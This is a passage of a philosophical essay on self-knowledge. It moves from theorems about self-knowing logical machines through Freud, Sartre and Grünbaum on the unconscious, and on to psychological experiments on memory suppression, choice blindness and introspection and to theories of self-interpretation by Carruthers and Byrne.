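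Alexander also describes results showing that several machines can be ordered so that each knows the exact code of every machine, including itself, and knows that all the machines below it are truthful. A higher machine can therefore know both a lower machine's code and that it is truthful, which the lower machine cannot do for itself. The order cannot descend forever, so there is a lowest machine with none below it.

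### From machines to people

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded from Gödel's work that if he was a machine of this kind, his nature prevented him from obeying the command to know himself. Alexander's machine shows that this is too strong, because it does know its code. It does not know that it never goes wrong, but no sensible person claims to know that about themselves. Whatever I know is true by definition, but that does not tell me which of my beliefs are knowledge. The human equivalent of the machine's truthfulness is that everything I conclude is true. Since I have been wrong before, I have good evidence that it is not, and Reinhardt's theorem therefore gives me no reason to think that I could never learn how my mind works.

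Unlike people, the machines also draw every logical consequence of what they know, have unlimited time and never forget. A person with a full description of their own brain could not read it all, let alone work out what it implied. That is a serious obstacle, but it comes from the length of the description and the shortness of life, not from Reinhardt's theorem.

The argument from counting carries over much better, because it requires only that a person's view of their own mind can take fewer forms than the mind itself. It applies to *mental* states, so it doesn't matter that Maria can't tell what each of her neurons is doing. But her beliefs about her mind are also part of her mind, which brings back Royce's equation. If each of her states needed a separate belief about it, and each of those beliefs needed another, she would need infinitely many beliefs.

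She could avoid this if knowing about a state meant being able to say what it is when asked. A pocket calculator can add any two numbers that fit on its display without storing a list of the answers. In the same way, Maria might know a great deal about her mind that she is not thinking about, and could answer questions about it one at a time. She still could not have all the answers in mind at once, and giving one would change her state before she came to the next. So a human mind could not realistically know all of itself at every moment, unless its feelings and its beliefs about them were bound together as tightly as the wired switches.

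But the arguments that a mind cannot contain a complete account of itself are about quantity, and they don't show what a person will miss. It might be something as unimportant as the number of speckles on a hen. No theorem about observers or programs gives a reason to expect her to miss her own envy.

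## Mental states hidden from their owner

If Maria was likely to miss her envy in particular, the reason must be something about the envy itself or about what she would like to be true of herself. Nietzsche briefly suggested a reason of this kind, and Freud built a theory on one.

Nietzsche opens the preface to his *Genealogy of Morals* (1887) by saying that "we men of knowledge" are unknown to ourselves. Scholars, he says, have never looked for themselves and are absent-minded about their own lives. He compares them to bees always carrying something back to the hive, and to a man so deep in thought that he starts when the clock strikes noon and asks what struck. Scholars likewise try afterwards to count the strokes of their own experience, and miscount. He concludes that the law "Each is furthest from himself" holds for them forever. This reverses a line by the Roman playwright Terence,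 in which a character says he is closest to himself.

The explanation is too weak to support the word "eternity". People who have never looked for themselves could start looking, and the man failed to count the strokes only because he was thinking about something else. Absent-mindedness also doesn't explain why people would miss envy more often than hunger. Nietzsche comes closer to explaining this in *Beyond Good and Evil*, where he describes a person who remembers having done something, is too proud to believe it, and eventually stops remembering. In the second essay of the *Genealogy*, he calls forgetting an active power that keeps order in the mind like a doorkeeper. He expects readers to recognise these observations and does not argue for them.

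### Gaps in conscious life

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, did argue. In *Das Unbewusste* (1915), "The Unconscious", he defends the belief in unconscious mental states as both necessary and legitimate. His case for its necessity runs roughly as follows:

1. Healthy and ill people alike have thoughts, and do things, that only further mental acts could explain, and they are not conscious of those further acts.
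2. If every mental act were conscious, these thoughts and actions would be disconnected and unintelligible.
3. If we suppose that there are unconscious acts in between, everything falls into a connected order.
4. A gain in intelligibility is a good enough reason to go beyond what we immediately experience.
5. So we may suppose that there are unconscious mental acts.

His examples are slips of the tongue, dreams and compulsions, but also ideas whose source we don't know and conclusions we reach without knowing how. Someone who has given up trying to remember a name may recall it an hour later while washing the dishes.

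Premise 2 is the most doubtful, because a physical process in the brain might fill the gap. Freud answers that people who insist on this are simply defining "mental" as "conscious". He adds that nobody has any idea what the physical process is like, whereas we can describe the missing links in the terms we use for conscious states, as ideas, strivings and decisions. His second point is weaker now that scientists know much more about how brains store memories. But the mental description is still hard to avoid in cases like the one in his *A Note on the Unconscious in Psycho-Analysis* (1912). A physician hypnotises a man and orders him to do something, such as opening a window, half an hour after he wakes. The man wakes with no memory of the order. At the appointed time he feels an impulse to open the window, and does so without knowing why. To explain what he does, we have to mention *what*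 the physician told him, so the order seems to have been both active and unconscious. Some psychologists suspect that hypnotised people are partly playing along, and insofar as they are, the case proves less.

Freud argues that the belief is legitimate because we already reason this way about other people. I am directly aware only of my own consciousness, and I infer from what others say and do that they have minds too. Psychoanalysis requires only that we "apply this process of inference to ourselves also", in the translation that Sugarman (2016) quotes in *The unconscious and the structure of the mind*. When I notice something in my behaviour that I cannot connect with the rest of my mental life, I should treat it as though it were someone else's and ask what would explain it. Freud observes that people readily interpret in others what they refuse to interpret in themselves. If Maria had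 seen a colleague snap at a newly promoted friend, she might have thought of envy at once.

Freud saw that this inference seems to lead too far, because we infer consciousness in other people and so ought to infer a second consciousness in ourselves. He gives three reasons against inferring one. A consciousness unknown to its own owner hardly deserves the name. The hidden processes also seem independent of one another, so we would have to add a third consciousness, a fourth, and perhaps an unlimited number. Most importantly for him, some of these processes have features that seem alien to us and contradict everything we know about consciousness. He therefore concludes that there are mental acts without consciousness.

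His first reason is weak, because a consciousness that I know nothing about might still be aware of itself, as yours is. His last reason takes away some of the support he got from other minds. I infer that you have a mind because you are like me, but Freud infers something unlike any mind I know, so his inference has to rest on how well it explains things. He compares his conclusion to Kant's warning not to mistake outer things as they appear for things as they really are. Freud thinks that mental processes, too, may differ from how they appear to us, though he hopes that they are easier to know.

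### Out of mind and kept out

At lunch, Maria is not thinking about her unsuccessful application for promotion the year before. If someone mentioned it, she would remember it immediately. Freud calls such states latent, or *preconscious* ("foreconscious" in the English paper of 1912).

Repressed states are also unconscious. *Repression*, as Freud defines it, prevents an idea from becoming conscious without destroying it. On his theory, every mental act begins unconscious and then undergoes a kind of test, which he calls censorship. An act that passes is able to become conscious, while one that fails stays unconscious but can still have effects. He compares this to photography, where every picture starts as a negative and only some negatives become prints. Leibniz's unnoticed perceptions were too faint or familiar to attract attention, but Freud thinks a repressed idea can be strong and still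 not reach consciousness.

Freud recognises repression by resistance. A person who tries to bring a repressed idea to mind feels a distinct repulsion, and a patient will put obstacles in the way of an analyst who tries to help. Suppose the friend had asked Maria at lunch, "Aren't you a bit envious?" If Maria had thought for a moment and said yes, the envy would only have been out of mind. If she had taken offence and begun to explain why nobody sensible would want the job, Freud would have suspected that something was keeping the envy out of her consciousness. But people who are not envious also take offence at the question, so her reaction would be weak evidence. As far as we know, she reached her conclusion a week later without any great struggle, which suggests inattention, or a brief reluctance to look, more than repression.

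Freud also found that telling patients about a repressed idea did not end the repression. At first they merely rejected the idea again. A patient who remembers what the analyst said has the idea in two forms, as something heard and as an unconscious memory of something lived through, and Freud thinks these are quite different even if their content is the same. A therapist might convince Maria that she was envious, giving her a true and well-founded belief about her envy, but she would know of it only in the way her neighbour might.

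### What the censor knows

If a test decides which ideas may become conscious, who carries it out? Sartre asks this in the chapter of *Being and Nothingness* on *bad faith*, or lying to oneself. An ordinary liar knows the truth and hides it from someone else. In bad faith the liar and the victim are the same person, who must know the truth to hide it, but must also not know it for the lie to succeed. Sartre nevertheless thinks that bad faith is common. He describes a woman on a first date with a man. She knows what he wants and that she will have to decide sooner or later. When he tells her that he finds her attractive, she takes only the literal meaning of the words, so that she does not have to decide yet.

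Freud's theory seems to remove the paradox by dividing the person into a part that deceives and a part that is taken in. Sartre describes the result as "a lie without a liar". But then he asks which part of a patient is resisting when the analyst comes close to the truth and the patient stops talking or abandons the treatment. It cannot be the conscious ego, which chose the treatment and has no better idea than the analyst of what the symptoms mean. Nor can it be the repressed wish, since on Freud's theory the wish is striving to become conscious. That leaves the censor, and Sartre's argument continues like this:

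1. The censor stops some impulses and lets others through, such as hunger and thirst.
2. To do this, it must know what it is stopping, and that this is something to be stopped.
3. All knowing includes consciousness of knowing.
4. So the censor is conscious of the wishes it represses.
5. It is conscious of them precisely in order that the person should not be.
6. So the censor is in bad faith, and Freud has only moved the paradox to another place.

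If Sartre is right, Maria's envy was never really hidden, because part of her was conscious of it and was deceiving the rest.

Freud would reject premise 3, which Sartre adapts from the philosopher Alain's claim that to know is to know that one knows. Sartre and Freud disagree about whether a mind can know or want something without being conscious of it, so Sartre needs a further argument to use this premise against Freud.

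Premise 2 is also doubtful, because one can sort things without knowing what they are. My eyelid shuts against an approaching fly before I know the fly is there, and a spam filter blocks some messages and lets others through without knowing anything about them. Freud sometimes writes about repression in this way. In the 1912 paper, the tendencies contained in an unconscious idea provoke "living forces" that oppose it. One can explain how this happens without a censor. When Maria starts to think about her friend's new salary, she feels a twinge of shame, and her attention shifts elsewhere because that has brought relief before. No part of her needs to know that the thought was envious. The philosopher Mark Johnston defended an account like this in 1988. He compared such habits, which serve a purpose without anyone intending them, to tropisms, the movements by which plants turn towards the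 light.

Johnston's reply explains avoidance better than it explains disguise. Freud thought that repressed wishes get past the censor by appearing in disguise in dreams and symptoms, and Sartre reasonably asks how a wish could disguise itself without some awareness that it was forbidden. The more ingenious the disguise, the less plausible it is that habit alone produced it. Someone who relies on Johnston's reply can still accept repression but should be suspicious of the cleverer interpretations of dreams.

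Another reply accepts the division and tries to make it harmless. In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), Donald Davidson imagines growing a beautiful flower because he wants you to come into his garden. You want to see it, so you come in. His wish caused yours, but it was not your reason for coming in. Davidson suggests that the same thing can happen within one mind if we think of the mind as having parts. Maria's wish to be a generous friend might cause her to believe that she feels only gladness, though the wish is no reason to believe it. Davidson's parts are only groups of beliefs and wishes that fit together, not little people with plans of their own. If they were more like people, Sartre could ask again whether the part that hides something is conscious of it, and we would be back to the second consciousness that Freud rejected.

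Sartre's objection is therefore strong against the idea of a censor who inspects ideas, but it does not show that a mind cannot have hidden states. He is probably right that some of what analysts call unconscious is not unconscious. He cites the Viennese psychiatrist Wilhelm Stekel, who treated women who did their household accounts in their heads during sex so as not to notice any pleasure. To distract themselves from the pleasure, they must at least have begun to notice it.

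### What the consulting room can prove

Some defenders of psychoanalysis have answered Sartre less satisfactorily. In *Of Words*, Sharpe draws on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan to read Sartre's early dismissal of the unconscious as itself a symptom. If a patient's disagreement counts as resistance and a critic's as a symptom, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

In 1915 Freud thought that success would settle the matter. If analysts could use the theory to influence people's conscious lives for the better, he wrote, this would be incontestable proof that the unconscious exists. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum attacked this kind of proof in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). He found the fullest version of it in the lectures that Freud gave during the First World War, and reconstructed it roughly like this:

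1. Only psychoanalysis can give patients a correct insight into the repressed causes of their neurosis.
2. Without such an insight, no neurosis is lastingly cured.
3. Psychoanalysis does lastingly cure some patients.
4. So the interpretations it gave those patients were correct.

The argument is valid, but Grünbaum saw no good evidence for the first two premises. Some neurotic people recover without any treatment, and others recover with treatments that don't try to uncover repressed causes. Without the argument, nothing rules out the old suspicion that patients say what their analysts expect to hear and feel better for other reasons. Trying to know their own mind might even lead a patient to believe in a wish they never had.

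Grünbaum also argued that the method would fall short even if analysts never influenced their patients. Suppose Maria lies on a couch, says whatever comes into her head about the evening, and arrives at envy. This shows that envy is on her mind, but not that it caused her outburst. To establish causes, one has to compare people who have the supposed cause with people who do not. Grünbaum thought psychoanalysis was testable, though mostly by studies outside the consulting room, whereas Karl Popper had complained that nothing could refute it.

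Thomas Nagel, among others, replied that psychoanalysis extends everyday explanations, which we accept without controlled trials. Nobody needs a trial to know that a man went to the refrigerator because he wanted lemonade. This is a fair defence of the simplest cases. We know a great deal about how thirsty and envious people behave, so it is reasonable for Maria to suspect envy. But Freud's 1912 paper also mentions a woman who vomits because of an unconscious idea that she is pregnant, and we have no comparable everyday knowledge of how such ideas affect people. Paul Ricoeur read Freud as an interpreter of meanings, but this claim is also about a cause, so Grünbaum's demand for evidence applies to it.

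### Trying not to remember

Psychologists have looked for repression in the laboratory for about a century. David Holmes reviewed sixty years of their experiments in 1990 and concluded that there was no controlled laboratory evidence for it. In 2001 Michael Anderson and Collin Green published a new kind of experiment that has since become standard. Participants learn several dozen pairs of words, such as "ordeal" and "roach". They then see the first words of most of the pairs many times. For some they have to think of the partner, and for others they have to keep it from coming to mind. The remaining pairs don't appear at this stage and serve as a baseline. Finally, the experimenters give participants a surprise test on every pair.

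Anderson and Green found that people recalled fewer of the words they had kept out of mind than of the baseline words. The result held with a fresh clue, such as "insect", which suggests that the memory of "roach" itself had become harder to reach, not just its link with "ordeal". But Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues, in *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*, could not reproduce the effect in three experiments. Wiechert and colleagues (2023), in *Suppression induced forgetting*, tested 150 people online after publishing their plan and also found practically no effect, though they warn that running the task online may have made a difference.

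The combined evidence is more favourable. In *Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval Suppression*, Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, who include Anderson, pooled 500 results from 120 studies. On average, trying not to think of something reduced later recall by about 6%, a small to moderate effect of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. The effect varied widely between studies and was larger for people's own memories and worries than for words or pictures. Wolsink et al. (2026) still describe the effects as "usually small, and occasionally null".

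Experimenters have also used unpleasant scenes instead of words. In *Direct Suppression as a Mechanism for Controlling Unpleasant Memories in Daily Life*, trying to keep scenes out of mind impaired memory for them, but the 24 participants could still identify 93% of those scenes later, compared with 99% of the baseline scenes. They also recalled fewer details, 9.8 on average instead of 11.1.

These experiments support Freud less than they might seem to. The participants suppress memories on purpose, because they were asked to, whereas Freud's patients do not know they are repressing anything. Freud also thought repressed ideas remain active, but Taubenfeld, Anderson and Levy (2018), in *The impact of retrieval suppression on conceptual implicit memory*, mention reports that suppression weakens memories even on indirect tests, where nobody is trying to remember. This looks more like fading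 than continued activity. If repression caused neuroses, one might also expect neurotic people to be especially good at it. But Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues combined 96 results from 25 studies and found that suppression caused forgetting in healthy people, though less in people with disorders that involve intrusive thoughts.

The experiments do help with Sartre's paradox. He insisted that in bad faith I must know the truth while I hide it from myself. The participants knew the word when they first pushed it away, and some could not recall it afterwards, so the knowing and the not knowing came at different times. Nietzsche's proud man could likewise begin by deliberately thinking of something else and end by honestly not remembering. In this way a person can hide something from themselves without any part of them keeping watch over it.

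### Whose hidden states?

Self-intimation is a claim about a person's own states, so a hidden state refutes it only if it belongs to the person it is hidden from. If Maria's envy belonged to a second consciousness in her body, she would have no more reason to know about it than about her friend's toothache. Freud advised treating such states as if they were another person's, which could have rescued the thesis, but he went on to reject the second consciousness. It is also more natural to say that the envy is Maria's, since it is about her career, draws on her memories, sharpens her voice, and is something she can come to feel consciously.

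The case against self-intimation does not depend on repression, though. Even if Freud's theory were entirely false, some lovers would still be jealous without knowing it.

Hidden mental states don't make one's existence less certain, because they need someone to have them, just as conscious states do. "I have a hidden wish, therefore I exist" is valid, but like Gassendi's argument from walking, it starts from a premise I might be wrong about.

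Nobody can falsely believe "I exist", whatever their motive for believing it. Perhaps we believe it only because we cannot bear the alternative, as a reader of Freud might suspect, but the belief would still be true. If there were two centres of consciousness in Maria, each could think "I exist" and be right, but neither would learn from this that the other was there.

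## Whether we know our own minds by inference

Freud advised people to interpret their own puzzling behaviour as if it were someone else's. Some psychologists and philosophers believe that people interpret all their behaviour this way without noticing, and that they infer most of what they know about their own thoughts and motives. Their case began with experiments in which people confidently explained their own choices and were probably wrong.

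### Explaining one's own choices

The best known of these is the stockings experiment, in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs and denied that position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, report that the 52 participants favoured the pair on the far right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly says the far left. The shoppers usually gave a worried glance when they denied the influence, which suggested that they thought they had misunderstood or were "dealing with a madman".

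In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. On average, learning the pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but hardly any mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

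People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib and found it just as moving. Yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the passage's impact.

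Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly lead someone to make it, not by remembering how they made it. People would therefore explain liking a pair of stockings by its fine knit rather than its place on a table. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that no one he strongly disliked was there.

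If this is right, people should explain their own judgements no better than outsiders can. Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job, in which the experimenters varied five facts, such as whether she had excellent academic results and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility, and said how much each fact had affected each rating. Outsiders who had not seen the file said how such facts would affect their judgement. For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the outsiders' guesses 0.98. For the other three ratings the readers' reports were inaccurate, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did no better. On all four ratings, readers and outsiders largely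 agreed with each other.

When both groups are right, their agreement proves little, because they could have reached the same answer in different ways. The stronger evidence is that the readers made the same mistakes as people who were only guessing. But critics who reanalysed the data objected to the statistical tests and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to how they had made their judgments.

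Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other weaknesses. They had picked situations in which they expected people to go wrong, although they were often mistaken themselves about which influences would matter. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they did not want to look silly. No one can tell which shoppers position affected, because about a quarter of them would have chosen the pair on the right even if it had made no difference.

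The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon objected to the kind of question the experimenters asked. They argued that people can report accurately what they are attending to if they say it as they go along, as someone multiplying 17 by 6 might say "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two". A shopper who has to explain a choice afterwards may never have attended to what the experimenter wants to know, and would then have to guess. Nisbett and Wilson had already written that their studies could not show what people would report if coached to watch their own thinking and interrupted in the middle of it.

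Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may even have been right. Suppose a shopper works from left to right and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse than the last. If the pairs are identical, she ends up with the one on the right, having compared quality at every step. Her answer that she chose by quality is then true, and position affected the result only by fixing the order in which she looked. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more general version of this objection, that sceptics have confused a decision process with its causes. This is a good defence of what the shoppers said, but they still didn't know that position had affected their choice, and anyone who wanted the best stockings would have liked to know that.

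Later studies have examined the process of choosing more directly. In five studies reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes to rent, and then to say how they had chosen. The researchers used computer models to work out from the choices how each person had decided, and compared this with what the person said. Morris presents the results as evidence that people can introspect on the processes behind their choices. Farber (2026), in a student thesis, reports limited self-awareness among 471 people choosing between foods. But each person made only 27 choices, between foods that differed in nine respects, so it is hard to be sure what guided any one person's choices.

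### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show only that people were wrong as a group. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect individual people's errors. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

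Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once. Including those who claimed afterwards to have noticed brought the total to no more than 26%, and people did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged those that did to be as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. The researchers called this choice blindness. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) found it again with jams and teas. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

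When participants praised the wrong face, what they said cannot have been their reason for choosing it, because they had rejected it. The raters could not tell these explanations from the others, but this does not show that people invent their reasons even when there is no swap, since a false report can sound just like a true one. The similarity also has a simpler explanation, which is that someone asked why they like a face will look at it. If it is the face they chose, they will probably find what attracted them before. Otherwise, they will find whatever is attractive about it.

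Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with 30 people and added an interview. After one of the three swaps, the experimenter returned the photograph face down and spent up to 45 minutes helping the participant relive the choice. He asked what they had looked at first and what had happened next, but never why they had made the choice. Participants detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) with the interview, compared with 16 of 48 (33%) without it.

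The interview clearly helped people remember, but it may not have given them access to their reasons. To detect a swap, they only needed to remember the face, and they had spent half an hour recalling it before they saw the wrong one. The interviewer also knew which photographs were false, although the researchers checked that he gave no hints about the faces.

What people report also depends on whom they are dealing with. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues showed 77 students pairs of faces on a computer, and the students detected about one swap in five. Partway through, a fake error message stopped the program for most of them, and an actor posing as a researcher came to fix it. He was self-assured with some students and admitted to others that he couldn't solve the problem. At the next swap, 44% of the students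 who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one. By the last swap the difference was no longer significant.

Some people may notice a swap and not mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had ruled this out. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) found that this happened often in two experiments with 64 people. In the experiment with colour photographs, participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time but correctly identified 84% after the researchers explained the trick. The ten people who had reported none identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted to giving reasons for pictures they had not chosen. Participants'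 pupils also widened at swaps they did not report.

Wide pupils show that something surprised the visual system, but the person may not have consciously noticed it. People's ability to pick out the swaps later is better evidence that they noticed. The results were less clear with faces, since participants neither reported nor later identified about a quarter of the swaps. So choice blindness may be real but less common than it first seemed. The experiments are also poor evidence that people misread their own minds, because someone who gives reasons for choosing a picture he knows he rejected is only playing along.

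Playing along cannot explain the case of P.S., whose surgeons had cut the nerve fibres joining the two halves of his brain to control his epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the half that controlled his speech and a snowy scene to the other half. They then asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he answered that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that produced this answer had received no information about the snow, yet he explained his choice fluently and sincerely, with no sense of guessing. In most people, though, the two halves are connected, so the half that controls speech can receive information about the cause of an action.

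### Describing present experience

All these experiments concern why people did something. Nisbett and Wilson granted that a person knows her current sensations and what she is attending to, and that she knows her emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. They denied only that she has access to the processes that produce them. If someone asks for your mother's maiden name, the name comes to mind, but you cannot say how you found it.

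The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people know even their present experience well. Many people say they see a broad scene clearly, with some haziness at the edges. But if they look straight ahead while someone moves a playing card in from the side, they find they can't identify it until it is almost at the centre of their view. He also asks people to picture the front of their house and say whether they see all of it at once and whether every part has a definite colour. Many hesitate or change their answers. In another of his examples, his wife tells him he seems angry about doing the dishes. He sincerely looks for the anger, finds none and denies it, but she may well be right.

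These cases do not all show the same thing. People who claim to see the whole scene clearly may be confusing this with the fact that they see clearly whatever they look at. The image of the house may itself be indefinite, like the experience of the speckled hen, and the hesitation may be an accurate response to it. The anger is the most serious case, because he is asking about something simple, attends carefully, and may still get it wrong.

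Schwitzgebel concludes that our judgements about the world "to a large extent drive our judgments about our experience" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He thinks they should, because judgements about the world are more reliable. He also worked with the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who gives people a beeper that sounds at random times and asks what they were experiencing just before each beep. He and Hurlburt interviewed one woman at length and still disagreed about how far to believe her. It is hard to see what could have settled the disagreement, since any other sign of her experience would itself have to be calibrated against somebody's introspective reports.

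Spener suggests getting round this by looking for skills that people could not have if introspection were unreliable. Anyone who can focus a pair of binoculars, for example, must be able to tell when things look blurry. This works well for blur and probably for severe pain, since people learn which movements hurt and avoid them. Schwitzgebel's examples suggest that introspection is less reliable about details, the general character of experience, and mild emotions, which would include Maria's envy at lunch, if she felt any.

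### Reading one's own mind

Ryle thought that people come to know themselves in much the same way as they come to know others, and do it better mainly because they are always there to observe. "We eavesdrop on our own voiced utterances and our own silent monologues", he wrote. Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, turns this into a psychological theory. It is about what philosophers call propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is raining, wanting it to stop, or deciding to stay in. The theory runs as follows:

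1. People have a mental faculty for working out what someone believes, wants or intends. Psychologists call this "mindreading", though there is nothing telepathic about it.
2. The faculty receives only sensory information that the person is attending to. This includes what they see and hear, and also their inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings.
3. Beliefs, wants and decisions are not sensory, so the faculty never receives them directly.
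4. To find out what someone believes, wants or has decided, it must therefore interpret sensory evidence.
5. It does this in the same way for oneself as for others. In one's own case there is simply more evidence, because nobody else can hear one's inner speech.

On this theory there are hardly any conscious beliefs or decisions. When the words "I'll stay in" go through my head, the words are conscious, but I infer that they express a decision. People know some states, such as itches, without interpretation, because the faculty for knowing our own minds starts from sensory evidence.

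To explain why self-knowledge nevertheless seems direct, Carruthers suggests that the faculty assumes, as a short cut, that people are in the states they think they are in and not in the states they think they are not in. The first half of this assumption is that people are infallible about their own states. The short cut is useful for judging others, because what they think about their own states is usually a good guide. When I apply it to myself, I don't consider that I might be wrong. If a friend says something ambiguous, I may wonder what she meant, but I accept my first interpretation of my own inner speech.

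Carruthers predicts that people will make the same kinds of mistake about their own minds as about other people's, and that nobody will lose the ability to know one but keep the ability to know the other. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich had argued that autistic people can know their own thoughts normally while having trouble with other people's, and that some people with schizophrenia show the reverse. Carruthers interprets the same research differently, so it has not settled the question.

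His favourite evidence comes from experiments on cognitive dissonance. Students who oppose higher tuition fees write essays in favour of them. Students who are made to feel that they chose freely to do this afterwards report much weaker opposition, or even support. Those who think they had little choice report the same opinion as before, though their essays are no worse. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked students in such an experiment what they had thought a week earlier. Those whose answers had shifted said they had held their new opinion all along.

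Carruthers explains this as follows. Students who think they freely argued for something harmful feel bad. When they get the questionnaire, they try out answers in their heads, and saying they do not much mind higher fees feels better because it makes the essay seem less bad. They give that answer, hear themselves give it, and conclude that it is what they think. If they had direct access to their real opinion, they would know they were lying and would feel worse.

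One can object that the students may have changed their minds while answering and reported their new opinion correctly. Carruthers replies that their opinions do not shift unless someone gives them a chance to express one, and that merely being asked a question is unlikely to produce a new belief. The second claim is doubtful, since people often decide what they think only when someone asks. A better test would be whether the new opinion lasts and affects what the students do, for example whether they would still sign a petition against higher fees.

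The philosopher Jordi Fernández objected, in a comment on Carruthers's essay, that the explanation relies on the students' wish to feel better, which plays no part when we judge what strangers think. So even if the students are wrong about themselves, they do not seem to be wrong in the way we are about others. He also pointed out that he knows he believes there are no clowns on Jupiter, though he has done nothing he could interpret. Carruthers answered that the wish affects only what the students *say*, and that they interpret their own words just as they would a stranger's. He agreed that the answer about clowns comes straight from memory with no interpretation. On his view, I come to know that I have the belief by saying it, aloud or silently, rather than knowing it first and then expressing it.

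This reply brings Carruthers closer to his opponents than his title suggests. If my words normally come straight from my beliefs, I can interpret them easily and will seldom be wrong, so I am in a much better position than someone who has to guess from my behaviour. Carruthers told Fernández that it is an open question whether people are more reliable about themselves than about others. He denies only that people's reports about themselves are so authoritative that others cannot normally correct them.

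Georges Rey, another commentator, thinks there is often too little evidence to interpret. He describes lying awake with an ache in his leg, an itch in his ear, and an advertising jingle and images of Paris going through his head, and then remembering a trivial encounter with a neighbour. He is confident that he is looking forward to Paris and resents the neighbour, but doubts that anyone could infer this from the aches and images alone. Rey suggests that mental states carry tags that mark them as wishes, doubts or resentments, much as the ending ".jpg" marks a file as a picture. On his account, people who misreport their thoughts have failed to notice the tags, as people sometimes miss things in plain view.

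Carruthers can reply that Rey has more evidence than the list suggests. The image of Paris probably comes with a pleasant feeling and the memory of the neighbour with a tightening in the body, and Rey knows whether he has booked a trip. It is unclear whether that is enough, because Rey, as he admits, knows of no studies of how accurate people are in such conditions. No one has observed the tags either.

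### Looking outward and making up one's mind

Boyle set out to explain why I can say whether I believe it will rain by thinking about the weather. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the best-known statement of this observation. If someone asks whether I believe there will be a third world war, I think about the international situation, just as I would if they had asked whether there will be one. My eyes, as he put it, are "directed outward". To answer, I need neither an inner sense nor evidence about my own behaviour.

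Alex Byrne treats this as a rule of inference, by which I reason from "*p*" to "I believe that *p*". It looks like a terrible rule, since most truths are ones I have no beliefs about. But it has an unusual merit:

1. I can infer something from a premise only if I believe the premise.
2. So whenever I reason from "*p*" to "I believe that *p*", I do believe that *p*.
3. So my conclusion is true, even if *p* is false.

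If I have misread the forecast and reason "It will rain, so I believe it will rain", my conclusion about my belief is true even though my premise about the weather is false. The rule does not work for other people, because I cannot safely conclude from "It will rain" that my sister believes it will. Byrne can therefore say that self-knowledge is inferential and still explain why it is more secure than knowledge of others. He agrees with Carruthers that we infer what we believe, but thinks we infer it from evidence about the weather rather than evidence about ourselves.

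Boyle, who traces self-knowledge to an awareness that already belongs to believing, objects that the reasoning would not look sensible to the person doing it, because the fact that it will rain is no reason to think that I believe it. Markos Valaris adds that one can normally reason from a mere supposition, but here one cannot. If I suppose that there is undiscovered gold under my garden, it would be absurd to continue, "In that case, I believe there is gold under my garden." So looking outward to learn what I believe is probably not ordinary inference. The method may still be reliable, as Byrne says, because only someone who believes that it will rain can sincerely begin with "It will rain".

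Nishi Shah and David Velleman pointed out another limitation of the method. By thinking about the international situation, I may form an opinion that I did not have when you asked. I will then know what I believe now, but not what I believed a minute ago. This may well be what happens to the students with the tuition fees. Suspended judgement is another difficult case. Fernández knows that he believes neither that the number of stars is even nor that it is odd, but thinking about the stars gives him no premise for Byrne's rule. On Carruthers' account, he also has nothing to interpret, unless he says "No idea" to himself.

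Byrne extends his account to every kind of mental state. On his view, I find out whether I want a swim by considering whether a swim would be good. Critics have found this less convincing than his account of belief, with good reason, since I can see that a swim would do me good and still not want one at all.

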